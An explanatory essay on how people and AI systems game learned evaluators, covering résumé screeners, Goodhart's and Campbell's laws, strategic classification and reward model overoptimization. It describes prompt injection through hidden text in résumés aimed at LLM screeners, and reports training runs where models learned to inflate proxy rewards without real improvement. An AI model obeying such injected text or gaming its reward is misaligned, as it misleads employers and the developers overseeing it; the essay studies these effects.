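# Gaming learned evaluators, and what widespread gaming does to their accuracy

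## What does it mean to game a learned evaluator?

A learned evaluator is a model fitted to data and used to score, classify or rank candidates such as job applicants, web pages, scientific papers or other AI models. Résumé screeners, AI search engines, AI paper reviewers and AI model leaderboards all work at least partly this way.

Candidates have a stake in the result, and many of them know or can guess what the evaluator rewards. Some respond by getting better at what the evaluator's user cares about. Others game the evaluator by raising their score without improving in that way. One applicant who does this can take a job from someone better. The effects are harder to see when half the applicants do it, or all of them. The answers can then differ on whether those who game are better off than if nobody had, whether any one of them could stop without losing out, and whether the evaluator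 still picks out the best applicants.

### From examples to a score

Suppose an employer wants to predict which applicants will do a job well. It collects several thousand old résumés (the examples) and attaches an outcome to each (the label), such as "hired" or a recruiter's rating out of ten. A program turns each résumé into numbers and uses a formula with many adjustable weights to compute a score from them. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the scores are as close to the labels as the program can get them. The employer can then use the formula to score new résumés that have no label.

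This procedure never measures job performance. The label records a recruiter's opinion, and the résumé contains what the applicant wrote. Both are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality the evaluator's user cares about. Bad labels can distort the results even before any applicant tries to game the evaluator. Amazon developed a CV screener and found in testing that it perpetuated the technology industry's existing bias against women, as Cofone and Strandburg (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*.

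Some employers skip the labelling. They give a large language model (LLM) the résumés and the job description and ask it who is best, without anyone having fitted it to the employer's own jobs. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and judge text. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use LLMs this way, though business secrecy makes it hard to count them.

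Validity is how well an evaluator's scores or ranks track quality. One way to measure it is the correlation between score and quality across all candidates, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Another is to measure errors in selection, either by how often the evaluator ranks the worse candidate higher or by how much quality the user loses by following it.

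Either measure requires independent knowledge of quality, which is scarce. Castleman and colleagues decided against using recruiters' ratings or records of past hires as the standard, since those decisions may be mistaken or biased. Instead, they used LLMs to write résumés whose order they knew in advance. From 186 real job descriptions, they generated base résumés with exactly the required qualifications, then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker ones by deleting required ones. A valid screener should choose the stronger résumé of a pair, which they call criterion validity. It should also ignore anything irrelevant to the job, so that two differently worded résumés with the same qualifications tie, which they call discriminant validity.

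Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, chose the stronger résumé in 96% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the candidates were equally qualified, the models did less well and often picked a winner anyway. The résumés in those pairs also carried different signals of race and gender, so wording alone may not explain the choice. The 96% figure overstates how well the model would do in real hiring, because one candidate in each of those test pairs had every qualification the other had and more, which is rare among real applicants, and none of the synthetic résumés was written to sway the model.

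### Gaming and improvement

Gaming a learned evaluator means changing its input to raise the score without raising the quality being scored, whereas improvement raises the score by raising that quality. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg make nearly the same distinction, describing gaming as making people look more eligible for a decision than they are.

Computer scientists who study strategic classification, in which the subjects of a classifier react to it, restate the difference in terms of cause. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) describes two pure cases. In the first, none of the features that candidates can change causes the outcome, so changing them doesn't affect it. In the second, candidates can change only their underlying effort, which changes the features and the outcome together, and gaming is impossible by assumption.

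Most real tactics lie somewhere in between, and placing them requires knowing what causes what. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of an employer who rewards punctuality. If punctuality makes people more productive, a worker who starts arriving on time has improved. If conscientious people merely tend to be both punctual and productive, the same worker has gamed the employer's measure. The paper includes a proof that successfully designing incentives for improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind.

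*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) avoids the need for the causal map by assuming that a candidate who acquires certain features becomes as likely to be qualified as people who already had them. This assumption is fair if the candidate completes a course, but poor if they only type its name in white text on a white page.

Some applicants really do hide white text in their résumés, which software extracts from the file and recruiters don't notice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found hidden text in about 1% of the real résumés they examined, most of it plain content such as lists of skills. Listing skills the applicant lacks is gaming on any definition. But if the visible page mentions "statistical programming" and the hidden list names two programming languages the applicant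 knows, the hidden words are true and may bring the score closer to what it should be. A recruiter could still object to the concealment, but that objection is about honesty rather than gaming. Gaming also need not involve a checkable lie. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, study subtle self-promotion that introduces no new qualifications, which is gaming if it raises the score. Both groups of researchers call their subject prompt injection, meaning text placed in a submitted document to influence the LLM that reads it.

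An AI-polished résumé is a harder case. Suppose an applicant has an LLM smooth the prose of a truthful résumé without adding any facts. The applicant is no better at the job, so a screener with perfect discriminant validity would give both versions the same score. If the polish raises the score above what the qualifications merit, the excess is gaming, even though the résumé is truthful. But the original may have scored too low. A nurse writing in her second language might describe ten years of intensive care so awkwardly that the screener ranks her below people with two. Polish that raises her to the rank she merits corrects the evaluator's mistake, and Cofone and Strandburg expressly exclude such corrections from their definition of gaming. A single rewrite can do both, correcting the score up to a point and inflating it beyond that. If the job consists largely of writing, the awkward prose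 was evidence about the applicant's ability, and the polish has removed it.

Coaching mixes real improvement with gaming. The psychologist Donald Campbell described an extreme case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell reported that people generally thought this scandalous but still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. A milder course might teach some of the subject and some of the test, and separating the two effects requires a fresh test of the same subject in an unfamiliar format. If the course raises a pupil's score by ten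 points and the fresh test shows a gain of four, then four points are improvement and six are gaming.

Adaptation can also help the evaluator's owner. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) models a decision-maker who does not know at first which features matter and learns this from candidates' attempts to raise their scores. The method needs data on outcomes, but an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires.

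The risk of gaming depends on the proxy. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing how a system works creates a serious risk of gaming only if the proxy is loose, candidates can change the features it relies on, the change is worth making, and it raises the proxy without raising real eligibility. Candidates cannot change their age or criminal record, but they can easily change text, so evaluators that work from documents are unusually exposed to gaming.

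### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who write about gaming usually cite Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, he recalls research, published in 1970, that found a stable relationship in Britain between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for ending direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, but it held for narrow money. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

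Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the papers in 1976, lists "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to mention the law. In its familiar form, the law holds that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once anyone puts pressure on it to control something. In his memoir, Goodhart instead describes a government relying on the regularity, and he omits "tend to".

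The better-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *Improving ratings* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar formula in 1996 and called it Goodhart's law. Strathern's example was examinations, and her narrower claim about them fits learned evaluators well. She wrote that the more a given performance becomes an expectation, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances".

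Campbell's law comes from the same paper as the Texarkana story, and Campbell presented a version of the paper in May 1974. The law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four mechanisms that go by Goodhart's name and acknowledges that Campbell arguably has precedence.

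Campbell's law fits gaming better than Goodhart's, because in Goodhart's example nobody was trying to fool the Bank of England. He attributes much of the breakdown to banks competing for deposits with better interest rates once the new policy let them, though his critics blamed lax monetary policy. Strathern's sentence is the most quotable of the three but the least careful, because it treats a measure as either good or bad, when a score can lose some of its validity and still be worth using. None of these laws specifies how much validity a score loses, or whether the loss grows or shrinks as more candidates adapt.

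### Ten applicants for one job

A small model makes those questions easier to handle. Ten people apply for one job, and an evaluator gives each of them a score:

score = quality + effect of gaming + measurement error

Quality is what the employer would pay for if it could observe it. The effect of gaming is the number of points a tactic adds to the score without adding quality, and it is zero for an applicant who doesn't game. A mixed tactic such as coaching adds to both quality and the gaming effect. Measurement error is everything else that moves the score away from true quality, and it can be large. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a study of LLM résumé screening, three LLM judges reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés, partly because one judge was more generous than the others. General leniency lets more applicants pass but doesn't change their order, so 39% probably overstates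 the noise in a ranking.

In the invented example below, quality runs from 10 down to 1, and the gaming tactic adds 4 points to the score of anyone who uses it.

| Applicant | Quality | Error | Score if nobody games | Score if F games | Score if F and B game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9 | +1 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| C | 8 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | +2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
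| F | 5 | +2 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| G | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| H | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even when no one games the evaluator, it ranks B first and A, the best applicant, third. The correlation between score and quality is 0.84. When only F games it, F rises from fourth place to first and gets the job. The employer hires an applicant of quality 5 instead of 9, and the correlation falls to 0.71.

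F's move hurts B because there is only one job. Suppose instead that the employer interviews everyone who scores 8 or more. With no gaming, A, B and D pass. If F games, F passes too, and the other three lose nothing. If all ten use the tactic, seven pass, and the employer has a longer and weaker list to interview. Under a threshold, one candidate's gaming takes nothing directly from another, at least until the employer raises the threshold. When the number of places is fixed, a candidate who gains a place takes it from someone else. The same holds for honest effort: *Strategic Ranking* (2021) notes that when places are limited, the number accepted does not rise to match even a large improvement by every applicant. Limited capacity also changes what employers want from a test. In the model of *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025), firms with limited room stop caring how many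 applicants they attract, care only about quality, and set harder tests. Many real systems combine a threshold with a fixed number of places. A screener may pass everyone above a mark to a recruiter who has time for five interviews, so the applicants are still competing for five places.

If B responds to F by using the same tactic, the adoption rate (the share of competing candidates who use it) rises to two in ten. B scores 14 and takes the job back. The adopter's gain over baseline compares this result with the one when nobody games, and for B it is zero because B was first then too. B's incentive to adopt is the job itself, which B would not have if it abstained while F gamed. When F gamed alone, F's gain over baseline and incentive to adopt were both three places.

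Validity doesn't track either of them. When both B and F game, the employer hires the same person it would have hired if nobody had gamed, so the selection error returns to its original level. The correlation has hardly recovered, at 0.72, because F still ranks above A and D. An employer with one vacancy would notice no harm, but an employer with two would also hire F.

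## Why does a score lose its link to quality when people optimise it?

In the ten-applicant example, the evaluator put B ahead of A before anyone had gamed it, because B's error was positive and A's was negative. Picking the highest score is enough to create a gap between score and quality, and gaming the evaluator widens it. Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. The regressional and extremal mechanisms arise from selection alone. The causal one requires the evaluator's user to intervene in the world, and only the adversarial one requires a strategic actor.

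### The four mechanisms in hiring

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score contains error. An employer who hires the top scorer selects for both quality and luck, because an applicant whose wording happens to suit the screener is more likely to come first. The winner therefore tends to be worse than the score suggests. A more accurate screener reduces the effect, but only one with no error would remove it.

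Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike those the score was tested on. Suppose past applicants listed between 5 and 20 skills, and those who listed more did better at the job. A screener fitted to these applicants may extend the pattern and give its highest score to someone who lists 90. That person may just be thorough, and the employer has no evidence either way because no past applicant wrote such a long list.

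In the causal case, the employer changes the proxy itself. Suppose diligent people tend both to earn a certain certificate and to work well, so the certificate predicts performance. The employer notices this and pays for all its interns to take the certificate course before deciding whom to hire. The course doesn't make the interns more diligent, and the employer can no longer use the certificate to identify the diligent ones.

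Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the employer's. An applicant who learns that the screener likes long lists of skills pads a list of 12 skills to 90. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such agents work through the other mechanisms. This applicant deliberately exploits the same extremal weakness that the thorough applicant triggered by accident. Whether the padding is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and on what the other applicants do.

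### Picking the best of 100

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose 100 people apply for one job and nobody games the evaluation. Each person's score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). On average, the winning score is about 3.55, but the winner's quality is only about 1.77.

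The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the highest draw is expected to lie half that distance above the mean, at 2.51. Multiplying this by the scores' standard deviation gives the winning score of 3.55.

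Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each must account for half of any given score. Half of 3.55 is 1.77. When the variances differ, quality's share of the score is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for normal distributions. If the error had twice the variance of quality, the winner's quality would average only a third of the winning score.

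An employer who expected the hire's quality to match the score of 3.55 would be disappointed, which is how *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional effect. Halving every score would make the forecast unbiased but leave the applicants in the same order, so the employer would still hire the same person. That person is also a good hire. A randomly chosen applicant has an average quality of 0, and the best applicant in the pool averages 2.51, so hiring by score achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

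Selecting from more applicants keeps raising the winner's average quality, from 1.09 with 10 applicants to 1.59 with 50 and 1.77 with 100. But the score becomes less useful for separating the best candidates from each other. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all applicants, about 0.38 among the top tenth of scorers and about 0.30 among the top hundredth.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let quality and error depend on each other, but assume that the two are jointly normal and that quality varies more than error. As the employer raises the threshold, the correlation between score and quality among those who pass tends to zero, yet their expected quality rises without limit, at a rate proportional to the covariance between quality and score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. Under these assumptions, a score that starts out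 positively correlated with quality remains worth maximising, however selective the employer becomes.

### When errors have heavier tails

That reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Software that scores résumés could produce heavy-tailed errors if it usually misjudged a résumé slightly but occasionally garbled a file and gave it a score that was far too high.

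An applicant who scores 10 could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the first combination is about 72 billion times more likely, because one deviation of 10 is much rarer than two deviations of 5. If the density of the error instead falls with the fourth power of its size, the second combination is about 17,000 times more likely than the first. A very high score then indicates a very large error, and the employer learns almost nothing about quality from it.

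*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of those above the threshold returns to the population average as the threshold rises, and the employer ends up doing no better than hiring at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected quality rises without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

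Before the quality of selected candidates falls back to the average, higher scores among them can come to indicate lower quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection tightens, the quality of the selected candidates rises at first and then drops sharply, and the correlation between score and quality among them turns negative. A weak candidate needs a larger error than a strong one to reach a high cutoff. Under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs, the further its score exceeds the cutoff on average. The weaker candidates among those selected therefore tend to have the higher scores.

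The opposite happens when quality has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and quality then tends to 1 at the very top, because an extreme score nearly always comes from extreme quality. This might apply to an employer looking for the rare programmer who is worth fifty ordinary ones, if the screener's errors are modest.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe more of the possibilities when quality has an upper limit. They study best-of-n selection, in which an evaluator scores n candidates and the user takes the one with the highest score. The first three rows below assume that error is independent of quality.

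| Type of error | Expected quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (tails that fall exponentially) | Rises to a plateau above the average |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | Returns to the average |
| Normal, but most variable for weak candidates | Can end below the average |

The case in the last row is the most worrying for hiring because it can happen without heavy tails. Suppose the screener judges experienced applicants consistently but unqualified ones erratically. With enough applicants, some unqualified person will get a positive error too large for any qualified person to match. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, this kind of error made the winner worse than a random pick, even in one case where the score had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

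A score can therefore track quality well across the whole pool but be unreliable among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 may only justify narrowing the pool to the top 49% of candidates, and even 0.99 only to the top 14%. In the normal example, a correlation of 0.71 was good enough for picking one applicant in a hundred. An employer can't tell from the correlation alone how selective it can safely be.

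### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiment that most later work on this subject builds on. They studied reward models, which are learned scorers used to train AI. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, labelled to show which one people preferred. Developers then adjust a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

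Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised responses against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

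They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n, where the language model stays the same and the proxy picks from its responses. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to make high-scoring responses more likely. To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score, with the original model's average set to zero:

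- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, among other things. At first the α term dominates and true quality improves. Once the β term grows faster than the α term, quality falls even as the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the original model's quality at twice that distance.

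The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then found that it still fitted samples of up to 60,000. This extended the tested range less than the sample sizes suggest, because d rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance.

In the normal example, the expected quality of the best of n applicants grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log n, and so does d when n is large. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors would therefore produce a roughly straight line, with true quality rising more slowly than the proxy score but never turning down, so it cannot explain the downturn in the curves. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation finds responses unlike those the proxy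 learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length long after it had stopped helping. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a different distribution of errors could also cause a decline.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, as unlikely in its experiments because the models seemed too weak to do it. True quality fell even in the best-of-n runs, where the proxy was used only to select among outputs from a fixed language model.

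The experiment's main weakness is that the gold reward model is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgement. The results therefore show how a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's. The experiment doesn't measure the further gap between the larger model's scores and people's preferences.

### What later experiments found

The rise and fall has also been observed with other kinds of evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

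*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with an LLM as judge. They trained models to satisfy written criteria for good medical and scientific answers, as graded by GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge had only been too strict, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have peaked and then fallen. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers did, but the answers also became more formulaic, which fits their explanation.

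In other experiments, the true reward followed a different curve. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model learned to produce the surface features that its proxy rewarded. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero throughout, so there was no peak at which to stop optimising.

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on tasks with checkable answers and found that declines were rare. In public sets of 32 responses per prompt, declines appeared only in code generation. They also generated 256 answers per problem for two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. None showed a clear decline when given both question and answer, but one did when given only the answers to the harder set. Its accuracy peaked when it chose from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256. These results limit how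 widely Gao's curve applies, but they can't rule out a decline beyond the largest n tested. In the simulations, some heavy-tailed errors still caused no visible harm at n = 512, although the theory guarantees an eventual fall.

The amount of training data also affects how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. Their theory treats the problem much like that of the 100 applicants, as a choice among normally distributed options based on noisy comparisons. It implies that the KL divergence should grow only about as fast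 as the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that, the developer risks optimising the proxy's mistakes.

### When does an optimised score stay useful?

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is too strong as a general claim. In the normal example, the winner gets better with every increase in selection. Some errors are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the case of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate, so it ranks them exactly as true quality would.

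There is some disagreement about how common the bad cases are. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise and fall in quality an "inevitable property" of a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the 2025 paper's analysis also covers conditions under which quality rises steadily, falls at once, or falls and then recovers. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't guarantee any one of these patterns.

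A proxy can stay linked to quality under heavy optimisation if certain conditions hold (Kwa and colleagues; El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi; Gui and colleagues). The safest case is when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but the link can also hold if quality has a heavier tail than the errors. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds the more practical condition that the proxy be accurate among the best responses, since average accuracy matters much less once selection is strong. Where these conditions fail, a proxy may still be useful under moderate optimisation. In Gao's experiment, stopping when quality peaked would have kept the gains.

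*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues for a principled limit on how far anyone should optimise general-purpose AI. El-Mhamdi and Hoang are also cautious, although they proved some of the reassuring results. They suspect that heavy-tailed errors become more likely once an algorithm changes the environment it measures, as a recommendation system does when it alters its users' tastes.

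The evidence on tails is mildly encouraging. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they think the errors probably depend on quality, which may matter more than the tails. If Gao's reward models also had light tails, errors independent of quality could not have produced the decline that he and his colleagues saw.

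The assumption that a score's error is independent of quality is even harder to defend when the candidates are people who know they are being scored. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their analysis leaves out malicious or adversarial players. An applicant who games a screener chooses part of the error in their own score, and a weak applicant who expects an honest application to fail may choose a large error.

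## When does it pay one person to game?

An applicant who can inflate their own score has to decide whether the extra points are worth the money or effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this decision as a game between a designer and an applicant, and most later models keep the same structure. Its opening example is a school that notices children do better when their parents own more books. The school could use the number of books to choose pupils, but books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy them just to get their children admitted.

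In the game, the designer moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts some sets of features and rejects others. A candidate with features x can then change them to y at a cost of c(x, y). The designer applies the rule to y but wants the decision to be right for x, the features the candidate started with. Every change therefore counts as gaming, and nobody in the model can improve. The candidate's best response is

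Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

A candidate who already passes has no reason to change anything, while one who would fail looks for the easiest way to raise their score just enough to pass, and does it if acceptance is worth the effort. The designer anticipates this and picks the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once candidates have responded.

### Where to set the bar

Suppose an employer accepts everyone who scores at least 70 on a test. Without gaming, the test is perfectly accurate, and the people who score 70 or more are exactly the ones who can do the job. Acceptance is worth 1 to every candidate, and each faked point costs 0.1. Candidates will therefore spend up to 1, which buys ten points, and everyone with a true score of 60 or more gets in. (A candidate who would have to spend exactly 1 is indifferent, and the example assumes that they go ahead.)

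The employer can correct for this by raising the bar to 80. A candidate who fakes ten points then needs an honest score of at least 70 to pass.

| True score | Bar at 70 | Bar at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 62 | Pays 0.8 and gets in | Stays out |
| 68 | Pays 0.2 and gets in | Stays out |
| 70 | Gets in free | Pays 1.0 and gets in |
| 75 | Gets in free | Pays 0.5 and gets in |
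| 82 | Gets in free | Gets in free |

Raising the bar from 70 to 80 restores the intended selection, so the employer makes no mistakes, but people still game. The candidates who game are now all qualified, whereas at 70 they were all unqualified. A candidate with a true score of 75 would have got in without gaming if gaming had been impossible and the bar had stayed at 70. Now they spend 0.5 on gaming, so their gain over baseline is −0.5. Their incentive to adopt is still +0.5, because the employer would reject them if they didn't game. Gaming is therefore in this candidate's interest, even though they would be better off in a world without it.

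### Who pays for the higher bar

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost to qualified people the social burden, and defines it as the average amount that qualified candidates would have to spend to get in, whether or not they actually spend it. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the burden is zero with the bar at 70. With the bar at 80, a third of the qualified candidates would have to spend 0.5 on average, so the burden is about 0.17.

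Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general, as long as it is always harder to look more qualified. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the original bar also imposes a larger burden. They advise employers to weigh accuracy against burden and choose a bar between the two extremes. In the example, a compromise imposes little burden. A bar of 75 lets in unqualified people with true scores between 65 and 70, which is half as many mistakes as before, and the burden is 0.04, a quarter of what it is at 80. Milli and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for an aid organisation after a natural disaster. People in need may find it very hard to meet a demanding rule, but people who game a lax one use up supplies that others need.

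### When gaming costs some people more

The example also assumes that everyone gives up the same amount to gain a point. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) drops that assumption and divides candidates into two groups, one of which gives up more to make the same change. For example, a poorer family gives up more than a richer one when both pay the same fee for a test-preparation course.

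Suppose half the candidates pay 0.1 per point, as before, and the other half pay 0.2. Spending 1 buys the low-cost candidates ten points and the high-cost candidates five.

| Bar | Low-cost candidates get in from | High-cost candidates get in from |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 65 | 70 |
| 78 | 68 | 73 |
| 80 | 70 | 75 |

The right bar is 80 for the low-cost group and 75 for the high-cost group. If the employer uses a single bar in that range, every mistake favours the low-cost group. The employer accepts unqualified low-cost candidates, rejects qualified high-cost candidates, or does both. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for any single bar worth considering, however the employer weighs the two kinds of mistake. In this example, the total number of mistakes is the same at every bar from 75 to 80, so an employer who only counts mistakes has no reason to prefer the bar that is fairer to the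 high-cost group.

In theory, setting a separate threshold for each group would solve the problem. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, considers a lender that offers a credit-building programme and wants to enrol only the people it would help. When gaming is equally hard for everyone, one correction to the threshold restores the ideal enrolment. When it is harder for some groups than others, a correction for each group does so, but a common threshold generally can't. In one of Bong's examples, applicants who find gaming easier can inflate their predicted benefit by 0.90, and those who find it harder can inflate theirs by 0.35. A common threshold of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but it also keeps out applicants in the second group whose true benefit is above zero but below 0.55, whom the programme would help. Hu and colleagues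 rule out separate thresholds because institutions can rarely set different rules for different groups, especially legally protected ones.

Another idea is to subsidise the people who face higher costs, but Hu and colleagues show that this can backfire. In one of their examples, the evaluator's best plan is to pay about 44% of the high-cost group's gaming costs while raising its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546. Before the subsidy, every qualified person in the high-cost group got in. Afterwards, some were rejected, and those who had to game to get in spent more than before. The low-cost group also did worse, and only the evaluator gained. The example shows that subsidies can hurt everyone they are meant to help, but not that they usually do. An evaluator could avoid the problem by keeping its decisions the same when it introduces the subsidy.

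Even when gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, one group can bear a greater burden if the score understates its quality. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Creditworthy black borrowers therefore need to gain more points on average to qualify for a loan, and the gap in burden widens as a lender raises its threshold. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to gain a point, so their calculations don't establish how large the gap in burden is.

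### When improvement pays better

Suppose candidates could also study for the employer's test, and each point of real ability cost 0.15. They would still game, because a faked point counts just as much and costs only 0.1. When there is one score and one decision, people raise the score in whichever way costs them less, which is usually faking.

An evaluator that combines several measures can sometimes prevent this. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who grades both a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of looking up answers online adds 3 points to the homework alone. Cheating raises either mark faster than studying does, but the teacher can still get students to put all their effort into studying.

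If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.7 points and studying still adds 2, so students cheat. In this simple version, where marks rise steadily with effort, cheating adds more than studying only if the test or the homework counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

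The general condition for the classroom is

(study's gain on the test / cheating's gain on the test) + (study's gain on homework / copying's gain on homework) ≥ 1.

The left-hand side is the number of hours of cheating and copying needed to replace one hour of study. Here it is 2/3 + 2/3, or 1 hour 20 minutes, so studying saves time. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes would be enough to replace an hour of study, and no grading scheme would get students to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can induce the effort the teacher wants, a weighted sum of the marks can too. But the teacher needs to know how productive each kind of effort is.

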